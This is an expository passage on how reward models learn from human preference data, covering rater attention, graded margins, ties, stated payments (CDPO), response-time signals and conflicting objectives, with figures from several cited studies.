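Collecting more choices doesn't separate the two causes. Xing proves that any utilities and any levels of attention can fit a set of choice frequencies exactly, given suitable defaults. If all defaults are zero, any utilities that rank the more frequently chosen response higher in each pair still fit, because attention can account for how much more often raters choose it. For example, Ana's 99.3% and 73% could also come from Ben if his attention were 5 on the landlord question and 0.2 on the birthday message.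 Without some limit on how attention varies, the frequencies determine only the order of the utilities, and the impossibility theorem applies again.

When attention is low, it also takes more judgements to learn even the order of the responses. In the pairs with a 55% majority, Xing's lower bound implies that it takes more than 80 independent judgements to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving attention roughly quadruples that number.

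Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank responses wrongly even when most judgements of every pair are correct. In one of Xing's examples, the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At one noise level, raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If they judge each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by these win rates, known as Borda scores, so it puts B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

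### Evidence from chatbot votes and a visual task

Researchers can look for cases like this example by comparing log-odds. If each response has a single score, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example they add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing checked for such mismatches in public votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing removed ties, then dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

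The mismatches accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In 2,000 simulations where every model had a single score, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score for each model therefore doesn't fully explain the votes, though it comes close. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes combine many prompts and people, and Xing notes that this mixing could produce the same pattern without any differences in attention. The test can also miss attention problems, because a general liking for a familiar format becomes part of a model's score.

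The second study used a task with a known right answer, so disagreement about values could not affect the choices. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the size of the difference, from 0 to 3 steps. Overall, the frequency of correct choices followed the logistic formula with a slope of 1.14, or about 76% correct at one step and 97% at three. This supports the original reply, at least for one kind of judgement repeated many times.

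However, the slopes for individual participants ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Given the same one-step difference, one person would choose correctly 61% of the time and another 94%. A developer who didn't know which rater made each choice could mistake a rater's accuracy for a large difference between the options.

Xing also calculated how much information a single trial provides. The choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference, though people may also look longer at what they are about to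 choose.

Response times are easy to record, but they may be less useful for long written answers. Kaufmann and colleagues found them a poor guide to preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons. They suggest this may be because its raters also had to label categories and write justifications, which added to the response times.

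## Recording preference strength directly

Instead of inferring preference strength from choice frequencies, a developer can ask the rater for it.

### Graded labels and margins

When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot, raters chose the better response and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, an option that also covered being unsure. The record holds the grade as well as the choice. *Llama 2* (2023) converts the grade into a number m, the *margin*, and subtracts it from the score gap in the usual loss:

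−log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m).

In one version, the four grades have margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one. The loss is 0.05 if the rater called the improvement negligible (margin 0) and 0.69 if the rater called it significant (margin 3). Training pushes the two scores apart about ten times as strongly in the second case. Lambert describes a variant in which raters score each response from 1 to 5 and the margin is the difference, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

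In Meta's tests, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin helped more. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which matters later in training because, with λ = 0.5, 3 extra points multiply the odds of the better response by about 400.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) had GPT-4 grade part of a public dataset on a similar four-level scale, and adding margins raised accuracy slightly in two tests, by 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points.

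In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), adding a margin alone made little difference on pairs with strong preferences, because their score gaps were already large. The margin worked better on these pairs when combined with *soft labels*, which express each preference as a probability instead of a certainty and keep the reward model from fitting the pairs too quickly.

Lambert reports that Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. Their raters still chose among four grades, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training treated the top two grades as the same and discarded pairs with the other two. This approach has the same benefit and limit as telling raters to call small differences a tie.

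The margins also depend on numbers that the developer chose arbitrarily. The label "significantly better" doesn't imply that an improvement is worth three slight ones. Whitfill and Slocum object to five-point scales for the same reason. A scale with a top grade also can't distinguish a response that corrects a dangerous medical error from one that is merely much clearer if the rater calls both significantly better.

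### Ties and partial labels

Liu and colleagues store the rater's answer as a number Z between 0 and 1. A clear win for response x over response y is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a clear loss is 0. The loss becomes

−Z · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − (1 − Z) · log σ(r(y) − r(x)).

For a tie, this loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. For Z = 0.75, it is lowest at a gap of 1.1 and rises if the gap grows further, whereas the margin loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

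To give the numbers a meaning, Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. A summary of the ICML 2025 version, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, uses 60% as its example, which would reduce the target gap from 1.1 to 0.4. The method assumes that the average of raters' labels matches the true share of the population that prefers the response. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But raters with similar backgrounds could all misjudge the public in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't correct that.

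Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is the same for any number of grades. Finer grades help only when data is limited, because they remove noise. For example, a rater who sees no difference between two responses no longer has to pick one arbitrarily. But the target is still a choice frequency, so a trivial improvement gets the same label as a vital one if everyone notices both.

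The experiments used simulated raters. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the probabilities, from which Liu and colleagues generated labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained two smaller reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from the training data:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
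| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On pairs from the same source as the training data, all the differences were below one percentage point. Finer labels also pass on more of the large model's knowledge, so the gains on RewardBench may not carry over to training on people's grades, which are less consistent.

Another experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. When half the pairs were ties, accuracy on familiar data rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 95.3% for Gemma, but accuracy on RewardBench fell slightly for both. Training only on ties failed because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

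Other researchers handle ties with a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + τ · exp(r(y))],

where τ is at least 1 and the probability left over after both possible wins goes to a tie. With τ = 2 and equal scores, a win for x, a tie and a win for y each have a probability of one third. With x ahead by 2 points, the probabilities are 79%, 15% and 6%. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated, because developers have to tune τ and the reward model's job is to score responses, not to predict ties.

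### Asking what an improvement is worth

In Whitfill and Slocum's labelling software, the rater puts the better response on top and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some items, raters instead stated how much the improvement was worth relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset combines both kinds of answer.

The record contains the prompt, the two responses and the amount w. The reward model then minimises the squared error

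(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

The best score gap is exactly w. Ana and Ben would enter different amounts, so a developer could tell them apart after one judgement of each pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate answers, this method always finds the most preferred feasible model. Their impossibility theorem rules out the same guarantee for methods that use only comparisons. The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. They also adapt DPO to use the amounts and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO).

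The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Some of the five labellers were undergraduates, and the others were freelancers who had rated language models before. They were paid about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other. They reported that entering an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. Only one labeller judged each training item. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

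One item with a high value, 6.34, was a request for common data structures. The better response listed several, and the worse one consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. An item with a low value, 0.13, had two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". Both values make sense, though the first pair is an easy test.

To check whether the amounts contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them with CDPO and another on the choices alone with DPO. On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's. This suggests that the amounts contain a pattern a model can learn. But CDPO, unlike DPO, trains a model to minimise this error. The DPO model could rank improvements by size fairly well and still have a large error if its predicted gaps were too wide or too narrow overall.

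They also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly around their centre than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That doesn't follow, because the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair but allows any distribution of true gaps across different pairs.

### Three training experiments

The first experiment tested whether the amounts labellers stated predict which model they prefer overall. Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge the models directly. The labeller chose the better response to each prompt, stated what each improvement was worth, and then chose between the two models. Whitfill and Slocum used DPO and CDPO separately to determine which model should get more weight in a mixture.

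CDPO favoured the right model in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 (91.67%) and DPO in 16 (33.33%). These counts add up to 60 because either answer counted as right when the labeller had no preference, which implies 12 such cases. In the other 36, CDPO matched the labeller 32 times and DPO four times.

This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, although order alone was enough in five out of six cases. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may exaggerate the advantage. The same labellers supplied both the amounts and the final choices, so they may have made those choices by adding up the amounts they had just entered.

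In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO used the exact score differences, while DPO used only which response scored higher. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B with each method and had the reward model score the trained models' responses. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods were about equally accurate on pairs with small score differences, but CDPO was more accurate on pairs with medium and large differences.

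They conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. The step counts support a ratio of about one seventh, and only for labels without human error. The reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results, so CDPO had access to the exact quantity used to evaluate it.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the real CardinalPrefs data and measured how often each trained model favoured the labeller's preferred response on held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

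| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as expected if it gives small improvements less weight. Whitfill and Slocum regard DPO's gains on style as wasted effort, which is reasonable if the stated amounts reflect what users care about. The style figures could come from as few as nine pairs, with DPO right on six and CDPO on five.

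Most of the other percentages are close to the 50% expected by chance, so neither model learned the labellers' preferences well. The results also depend heavily on the KL coefficient. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%, while at 0.25 both did so in 34%. CDPO scored higher than DPO on the weighted measures at all three coefficients tested. The methods differed by less than half a percentage point on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper gives no significance tests for the second and third experiments.

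### Which pair is easier to judge?

Raters can also convey strength without giving a number. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show the rater two pairs and ask which pair is easier to tell apart. The rater then picks the better option in that pair and skips the other pair. This records one ordinary comparison and a judgement that the gap between its options is larger than the gap in the skipped pair.

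Enough judgements of this kind can reveal the relative sizes of gaps. Suppose a prompt has three responses, with the best worth 1, the worst worth 0 and the middle one worth m. If the rater finds it easier to tell the middle response from the worst than from the best, m is above 0.5, provided that ease reflects the size of the gap. Further questions involving other responses can narrow the range for m. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of all the gaps determines the utilities except for their zero point and unit. If the two pairs came from different prompts, the answers could also show which prompt had the larger gap between its responses, which ordinary comparisons can't show.

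In experiments where robots learned to move or handle objects, *Comparing Comparisons* reports faster learning than with earlier methods and questions that were easier to answer. For written responses, the pair that is easier to judge may not be the one with the more important difference, as with the spelling mistake and the medical error, so an honest rater could put the spelling pair first. Asking which improvement matters more would avoid this problem, but the rater would have to judge both pairs.

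### Response times and agreement among raters

Raters also leave signs of preference strength without answering an extra question, such as how quickly they choose and how often they agree with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from such signals without assuming how many seconds correspond to what gap. It works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group. With response times, each group contains one rater's comparisons, because some people read faster than others.
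2. Order the comparisons in each group from the strongest signal to the weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial last item with a fixed score of 0.
4. Fit the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, treating the comparisons as the items and the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses as each item's score.

Suppose a rater makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives them gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of the order from fastest to slowest, with the artificial item last, is 16%. If the model instead gives the fastest choice a gap of 0.5 and the slowest 1.7, the probability drops to 4%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would have the same total loss in both cases, because the set of gaps is the same. The artificial item keeps the gaps positive, so the chosen responses score higher than the rejected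 ones. A group with only one comparison gives the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix in labels that have no strength signal.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on artificial data, running 100 trials per setting with only 50 training comparisons each. When choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, ResponseRank raised the correlation between true and estimated gap sizes from 0.53 to 0.68, and accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8%. With a psychological model of decision-making that produced noisier response times, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. Across the settings, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

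ResponseRank uses only the order of the response times, which made a large difference when raters worked at different speeds. On noise-free data, a rival method that converted seconds directly into gap sizes reached a correlation of 0.70 when all simulated raters worked at the same speed, but only 0.23 when their speeds differed. ResponseRank stayed at about 0.67.

They then used MultiPref, in which 227 people compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements of each pair. They tried three signals of preference strength and averaged the results over 30 training runs. Using agreement among the four raters improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and reached ordinary training's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own descriptions of their preferences as slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p =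 0.414). Using response times didn't help.

Even random strength orders beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline on MultiPref's own test pairs, so part of the improvement there came from the form of the loss. Random orders didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement seems to come from the signal itself. But measuring agreement requires several judgements of each pair, so using 30% fewer pairs doesn't save work unless the developer collects those judgements anyway. Agreement also makes a preference look weak when two groups of raters strongly prefer opposite answers.

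Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet used these reward models to train a language model. They did train controllers for simulated robots and driving, taking preference strength from the simulator's own rewards. Performance generally improved, but many differences were within the margin of error across five runs.

### Do the numbers measure preference?

A common objection to numerical feedback is that people use scales differently. Whitfill and Slocum reply that money is a familiar scale, and divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts. This corrects for a labeller who doubles every amount, but not for the differences in spacing that Wang and Shah describe. Whitfill and Slocum find that the distribution of the combined amounts has a single peak after the correction, but overlapping scales with different spacing could also produce a single peak.

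The payments are also hypothetical, whereas in an ideal study raters would sometimes have to pay and would then receive the better response. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues for their view that real and hypothetical payments usually give broadly similar results. Exaggeration does no harm if it is uniform, but raters would distort training if they exaggerated more for some topics than for others, perhaps because naming a large amount for medical accuracy sounds responsible.

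A dollar also matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, makes this objection to the use of money in engineering and policy decisions, and adds that an extra million can matter differently on top of 10 million than on top of 100 million. This second effect is probably minor for small improvements to chatbot responses. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation corrects for differences in wealth if wealth only scales the amounts. A rich rater who enters $20 and $4 then has the same influence as a poor one who enters $5 and $1. But the division also removes real differences in how much people care about the responses overall.

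Wolfert argues more broadly that putting everything into one unit doesn't prove that the unit measures preference, whether it is euros or points. The margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are a clear example. Binary labels have the same problem, because training still relies on the gaps that a reward model infers from them. Stated amounts therefore only need to be more accurate than those inferred gaps. The experiment with 401 choices between whole models supports this, but only for a handful of labellers and models that differed on three prompts.

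Numbers may also be harder for raters to give. In a study of robot training, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that people considered comparisons with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than feedback on a scale. Scale feedback did better on some quantitative measures, but the quality of the robots' learned behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

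Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to obtain cardinal data. Given three responses, a rater might choose between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst. If the rater is indifferent when the chance of the best response is 70%, the middle response is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The rater never has to name a price, but finding the point of indifference takes several questions for each response.

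## How one choice hides the weighing of several objectives

Even a developer who knew how strongly a rater preferred a response wouldn't know what the rater liked about it. One response can be more accurate but colder than another, or safer but less useful, and the rater has to weigh these *objectives* against each other to choose. A *trade-off weight* is how much one objective counts relative to another in that choice. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the objectives that a reward model compresses into one number.

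### A choice gives the sign of a weighted sum

Suppose that a rater's overall utility for a response is a weighted sum of its scores on m objectives. The difference in utility between responses x and y is then

u(x) − u(y) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ,

where wⱼ is the weight of objective j and dⱼ is how much better x is than y on that objective. A rater who makes no mistakes picks x when the sum is positive. The choice reveals the sign of the sum but not its size or the terms that went into it.

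Take two objectives, accuracy with weight a and warmth with weight b, and a rater who compares new responses with an existing one:

- The rater accepts a response that is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less warm. So 2a − b is above zero, and the ratio a/b is above 0.5.
- The rater rejects a response that is 1 point more accurate and 3 points less warm. So a − 3b is below zero, and a/b is below 3.
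- A new response is 1 point more accurate and 1 point less warm. The rater should accept it if a/b is above 1, but the earlier choices allow anything between 0.5 and 3.

Asking the rater about the new response would narrow the range to 0.5–1 or 1–3, and further well-chosen pairs would keep narrowing it. Pairs in which one response is both more accurate and warmer don't help, because the rater would choose that response with any positive weights. With three objectives there are two ratios to find, and each choice rules out only some combinations.

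A developer can't infer the overall size of the weights from error-free choices, but this wouldn't matter if the same weights applied to every prompt. If accuracy had twice the weight of warmth, one point of accuracy on one prompt would be worth two points of warmth on another, so the developer could compare improvements across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns algorithms that must work for every consistent preference, and assuming fixed weights excludes most of those preferences.

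But this calculation needs the scores on each objective, which an ordinary comparison doesn't include. If the rater overlooks a wrong legal deadline and picks the warmer response, a developer could conclude that the rater cares little about accuracy. The calculation also works only if a point of accuracy counts the same in a medical answer as in a film quiz.

Recording preference strength has the same limitation. If the rater values the accepted response at 3 more than the existing one, then 2a − b = 3, which fits weights of 2 and 1 as well as 3 and 3. If the rater also values the rejected response at 1 less than the existing one, only weights of 2 and 1 fit both answers. Again, this works only if the developer knows how the responses differ in accuracy and warmth.

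### When the weights change or don't exist

A rater may reasonably want accuracy in a legal answer and warmth in a message of condolence. Suppose the rater accepts a loss of 3 points of warmth for 1 more point of accuracy in the legal answer, but refuses to lose 1 point of warmth for 2 more points of accuracy in the condolence message. A point of accuracy is then worth at least 3 points of warmth in the legal answer and less than 0.5 in the condolence message, so no single ratio fits both choices.

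A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn different weights for different kinds of prompts if it has enough comparisons of each kind. The comparisons then no longer show how large the weights for legal questions are relative to those for condolences, and the impossibility theorem applies again. People may also weigh the same attributes differently when the question format changes, according to psychological research cited by Flanigan and Si (2026) in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

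Some people may not use fixed weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the 5 to 10 years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Seven participants ignored small differences even in features they considered relevant.

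Ignoring small differences can produce choices that no set of weights explains. Suppose responses A, B and C score 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on accuracy and 2, 1 and 0 on warmth. A rater who puts accuracy first but ignores accuracy gaps below 1 prefers A to B and B to C for their warmth, but C to A for its accuracy. A reward model gives each response one score, so it must mispredict at least one of these choices. The kidney interviews included only three comparisons per person, too few to show whether people really make circular choices like these.

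Strict priorities are easier to handle. A rater who would never trade accuracy for warmth has no true exchange rate between the two, but a very large weight on accuracy gives the same choices unless the differences in accuracy are tiny.

### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si study a person who holds several *priorities* that don't always combine into a clear answer. Their model applies to any *decision rule*, meaning anything that gives an output for each possible input. A language model is a decision rule whose inputs are prompts and whose outputs are responses. Flanigan and Si mostly have simpler decisions in mind, though, such as who should receive a kidney.

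In their model, each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a given pair of responses, they add up the evidence on each side separately:

- s⁺ is the sum of weight times gap over the priorities that favour x.
- s⁻ is the same sum over the priorities that favour y.

The total evidence is r = s⁺ + s⁻, and the net evidence is κ = s⁺ − s⁻. The person is *indifferent* if r is below a threshold τᵣ. If r reaches that threshold but the size of κ is less than a fraction τₖ of r, the person is *conflicted*. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

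With equal weights on accuracy and warmth and both thresholds at 0.25, three pairs could look like this:

| How x differs from y | s⁺ | s⁻ | Total | Net | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy +0.1, warmth −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Accuracy +0.8, warmth −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflicted |
| Accuracy +0.8, warmth −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Prefers x |

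The Bradley-Terry model uses only the net evidence, so it predicts an even split both when a person is indifferent between two responses and when they are torn between equally strong reasons for each. A forced choice also produces the same kind of label in both cases. Yet a developer can safely choose either response when the person is indifferent, whereas a conflicted person has strong reasons to object to both. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

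The paper proves that Bradley-Terry and similar models are exactly the special case of its model in which both thresholds are zero and each priority is applied to one input at a time. In that case, being undecided means only that the choice is close to random.

### Evidence that people can report being undecided

A developer could let raters say they are undecided instead of forcing them to choose. To check whether people experience and express indecision, Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of it, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying the decision was hard. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two of their three comparisons. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

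These numbers probably overstate how often people are undecided in ordinary comparisons. Keswani and colleagues designed one comparison around a dilemma for each participant and took the other two from a study in which many people had changed their answers. People also hedge often in speech, and a hedge can reflect either conflict or indifference.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence from a survey that asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 62 people could express indecision by answering that a coin flip should decide, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). Another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

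If people asked for a coin flip only when they favored neither patient, the two groups' votes should match once the coin flips are either dropped or split equally between the patients. But the more popular patient in each question received 83% of the forced votes, compared with 89% of the other group's votes when McElfresh and colleagues dropped the coin flips and 77% when they split them. They conclude that people can be undecided even when the options aren't equal in value.

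To match the forced votes, about 70% of the undecided answers would have had to go to the more popular patient, so a coin-flip answer isn't equivalent to a random choice. The result doesn't establish why people gave that answer. Conflicted people might split this way when forced to choose, but so might people who had a slight leaning and didn't think it was worth acting on. Ties on ordinary rating screens are similarly ambiguous.

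### What forced choices cost in simulations

Flanigan and Si used simulations to test how well an algorithm could learn a person's weights from comparisons. Each decision offered five candidates with random scores between 0 and 1 on five objectives. They created 40 simulated people with different weights and gave the algorithm the candidates' scores. The algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those likely to be most informative.

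In the first experiment, the algorithm assumed that all choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed it only when they had a clear preference, and settled conflict and indifference in other ways. Both thresholds were 0.25.

| How people chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important objective that differed | 1.1% | 17% |
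| By which candidate was more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the utility lost by following the learned weights, relative to the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest loss any decision could produce, as a share of the largest possible gap.

The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. When people fell back on their most important objective, the algorithm overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. The learned weights usually led to a good candidate, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know how much a person values each objective.

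Forced choices did little harm on average partly because Flanigan and Si measure loss by the weighted sum of the priorities. This sum is close to zero for the pairs that leave people conflicted, so either choice counts as a small loss. They don't claim that a person would most want the rule with the highest weighted sum. If a conflicted person sees both options as serious losses, the measure still counts either choice as a small loss.

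### What reports of indecision add

The second experiment let the simulated people say that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si compared this with two alternatives. In one, people always chose and followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In the other, people reported indecision but the algorithm discarded those answers. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

| Method | Weight error after 100 comparisons (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 comparisons |
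|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices that follow Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

When the simulated people could report indecision, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 comparisons, a realistic number to ask of one person. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error after 100 comparisons was 0.62 if undecided answers were discarded and 0.012 if they were used. Forced choices did better only when the simulated people were undecided most of the time. Flanigan and Si consider the comparison with forced choices unrealistic because it assumes that people resolve even extreme indecision exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

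The accuracy and warmth example shows why an undecided answer is useful. The ratio of the weights was between 0.5 and 3, and the new response gained 1 point of accuracy and lost 1 point of warmth. A forced choice would show only whether the ratio is above or below 1. If the rater can report conflict and τₖ is 0.25, a report of conflict means the ratio is between 0.6 and 1.67. Accepting the response then means the ratio is above 1.67, and rejecting it means the ratio is below 0.6. The option to report conflict therefore makes acceptances and rejections more informative too.

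Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference to learning speed, so a single "undecided" button would have been enough here. The algorithm also learned almost as quickly when it estimated the thresholds along with the weights.

However, the simulated people were unusually good at reporting their indecision. They reported indifference without error, because Flanigan and Si added noise only to the boundaries between conflict and clear preferences. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real raters might also press "undecided" to avoid thinking about a difficult pair. They add that the benefit could be smaller when the algorithm can't choose which pairs to ask about, as is usually the case with an existing dataset.

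These simulations show that forced choices can discard information about a person's weights even when that person answers honestly. But none of them involved training a reward model or a language model, so they don't show that an "undecided" button would improve a chatbot or reduce the number of comparisons needed by a similar factor. The algorithm had exact scores on five known objectives, while a reward model has to infer from text which objectives matter and how well each response meets them. The algorithm also learned one person's weights at a time, whereas preference datasets usually combine many people's choices.

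### Priorities about the whole model

Accuracy and warmth are properties of a single response, but people can also care about how a model behaves across many conversations, for example whether it gives the same advice to two users whose messages differ only in the user's gender. Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* if the better response to one prompt can depend on how the model responds to others.

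One of their examples, which divides two goods between two people, also applies to a chatbot that recommends bakeries. Suppose a town has two equally good bakeries, the rater's cousin owns the first, and two users ask for a recommendation. The rater puts a weight of 0.9 on giving each bakery one recommendation and 0.1 on favouring the cousin.

The rating screen shows only one user's question. The fairer choice is the bakery the model doesn't recommend to the other user, but the rater doesn't know which one that is. From the rater's view, fairness favors neither bakery. Only the small preference for the cousin is left, so the rater picks the first bakery for both users.

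A model trained on these choices would always recommend the cousin's bakery. This is worth 0.1 by the rater's weights, whereas recommending each bakery once is worth 0.95. The rater would have made the same choices without caring about fairness at all. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly like this on every pair, no amount of comparison data can reveal its weight, which could be anything from 0 to just below 1.

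Asking how much better one recommendation is than the other wouldn't solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee for stated payments assumes that a model's value is a sum over separate prompts, and the fairness of the two recommendations can't be split up by prompt.

The proof also assumes that the rater gives equal weight to every way the model might behave elsewhere. If the screen showed that the model usually recommended the first bakery, the rater could choose the second to balance those recommendations. Exact cancellation is probably rare outside small examples, but an inseparable priority that has some effect on the choices can still mislead a developer.

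Suppose the rater has no cousin in the business and wants 55% of recommendations to go to the first bakery and 45% to the second. With two users, one recommendation each is the closest match. Flanigan and Si measure the mismatch by adding up the squared differences from the target shares. Compared with recommending the second bakery, recommending the first lowers the mismatch by 0.60 if the other user gets the second, and raises it by 0.40 if the other user gets the first. A rater who averages the two cases picks the first bakery for both users. A reward model that scores each prompt separately would then favour giving it 100% of the recommendations.

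Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution and fair procedures, but don't measure how often these concerns affect judgements of chatbot responses. These concerns probably matter little for a question about grammar, but could matter more for recommendations, political topics or advice about scarce resources, where the same model answers many people.

### Asking for the priorities themselves

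Flanigan and Si suggest that developers ask people to describe their priorities in words before comparing responses. The developer would turn each description into a formula for how well a rule satisfies that priority, then use the comparisons to estimate each priority's weight. Asking people to explain particular choices could remind them of priorities they had forgotten, and the developer could then reinterpret their earlier answers.

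This would help with the 55% target, because an algorithm that took the target into account could explain why the rater kept choosing the first bakery. When a priority cancels out on every pair, the developer would also need questions about the model's behaviour as a whole, such as whether it should recommend each bakery equally often.

Flanigan and Si haven't tested this approach with people. Turning words into formulas could introduce its own errors, since someone who wants a model to treat users equally might mean that it should do so as often as possible or without exception. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several interpretations open and asking further questions when the difference between them would affect a decision.

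## Mixed objectives in preference datasets and the use of separate labels

A developer can ask raters separate questions, such as which response is more helpful and which is less harmful, instead of inferring their priorities from one overall choice. Several public datasets contain such separate labels, so researchers can count how often the preferred response differs between questions.

### How often objectives disagree

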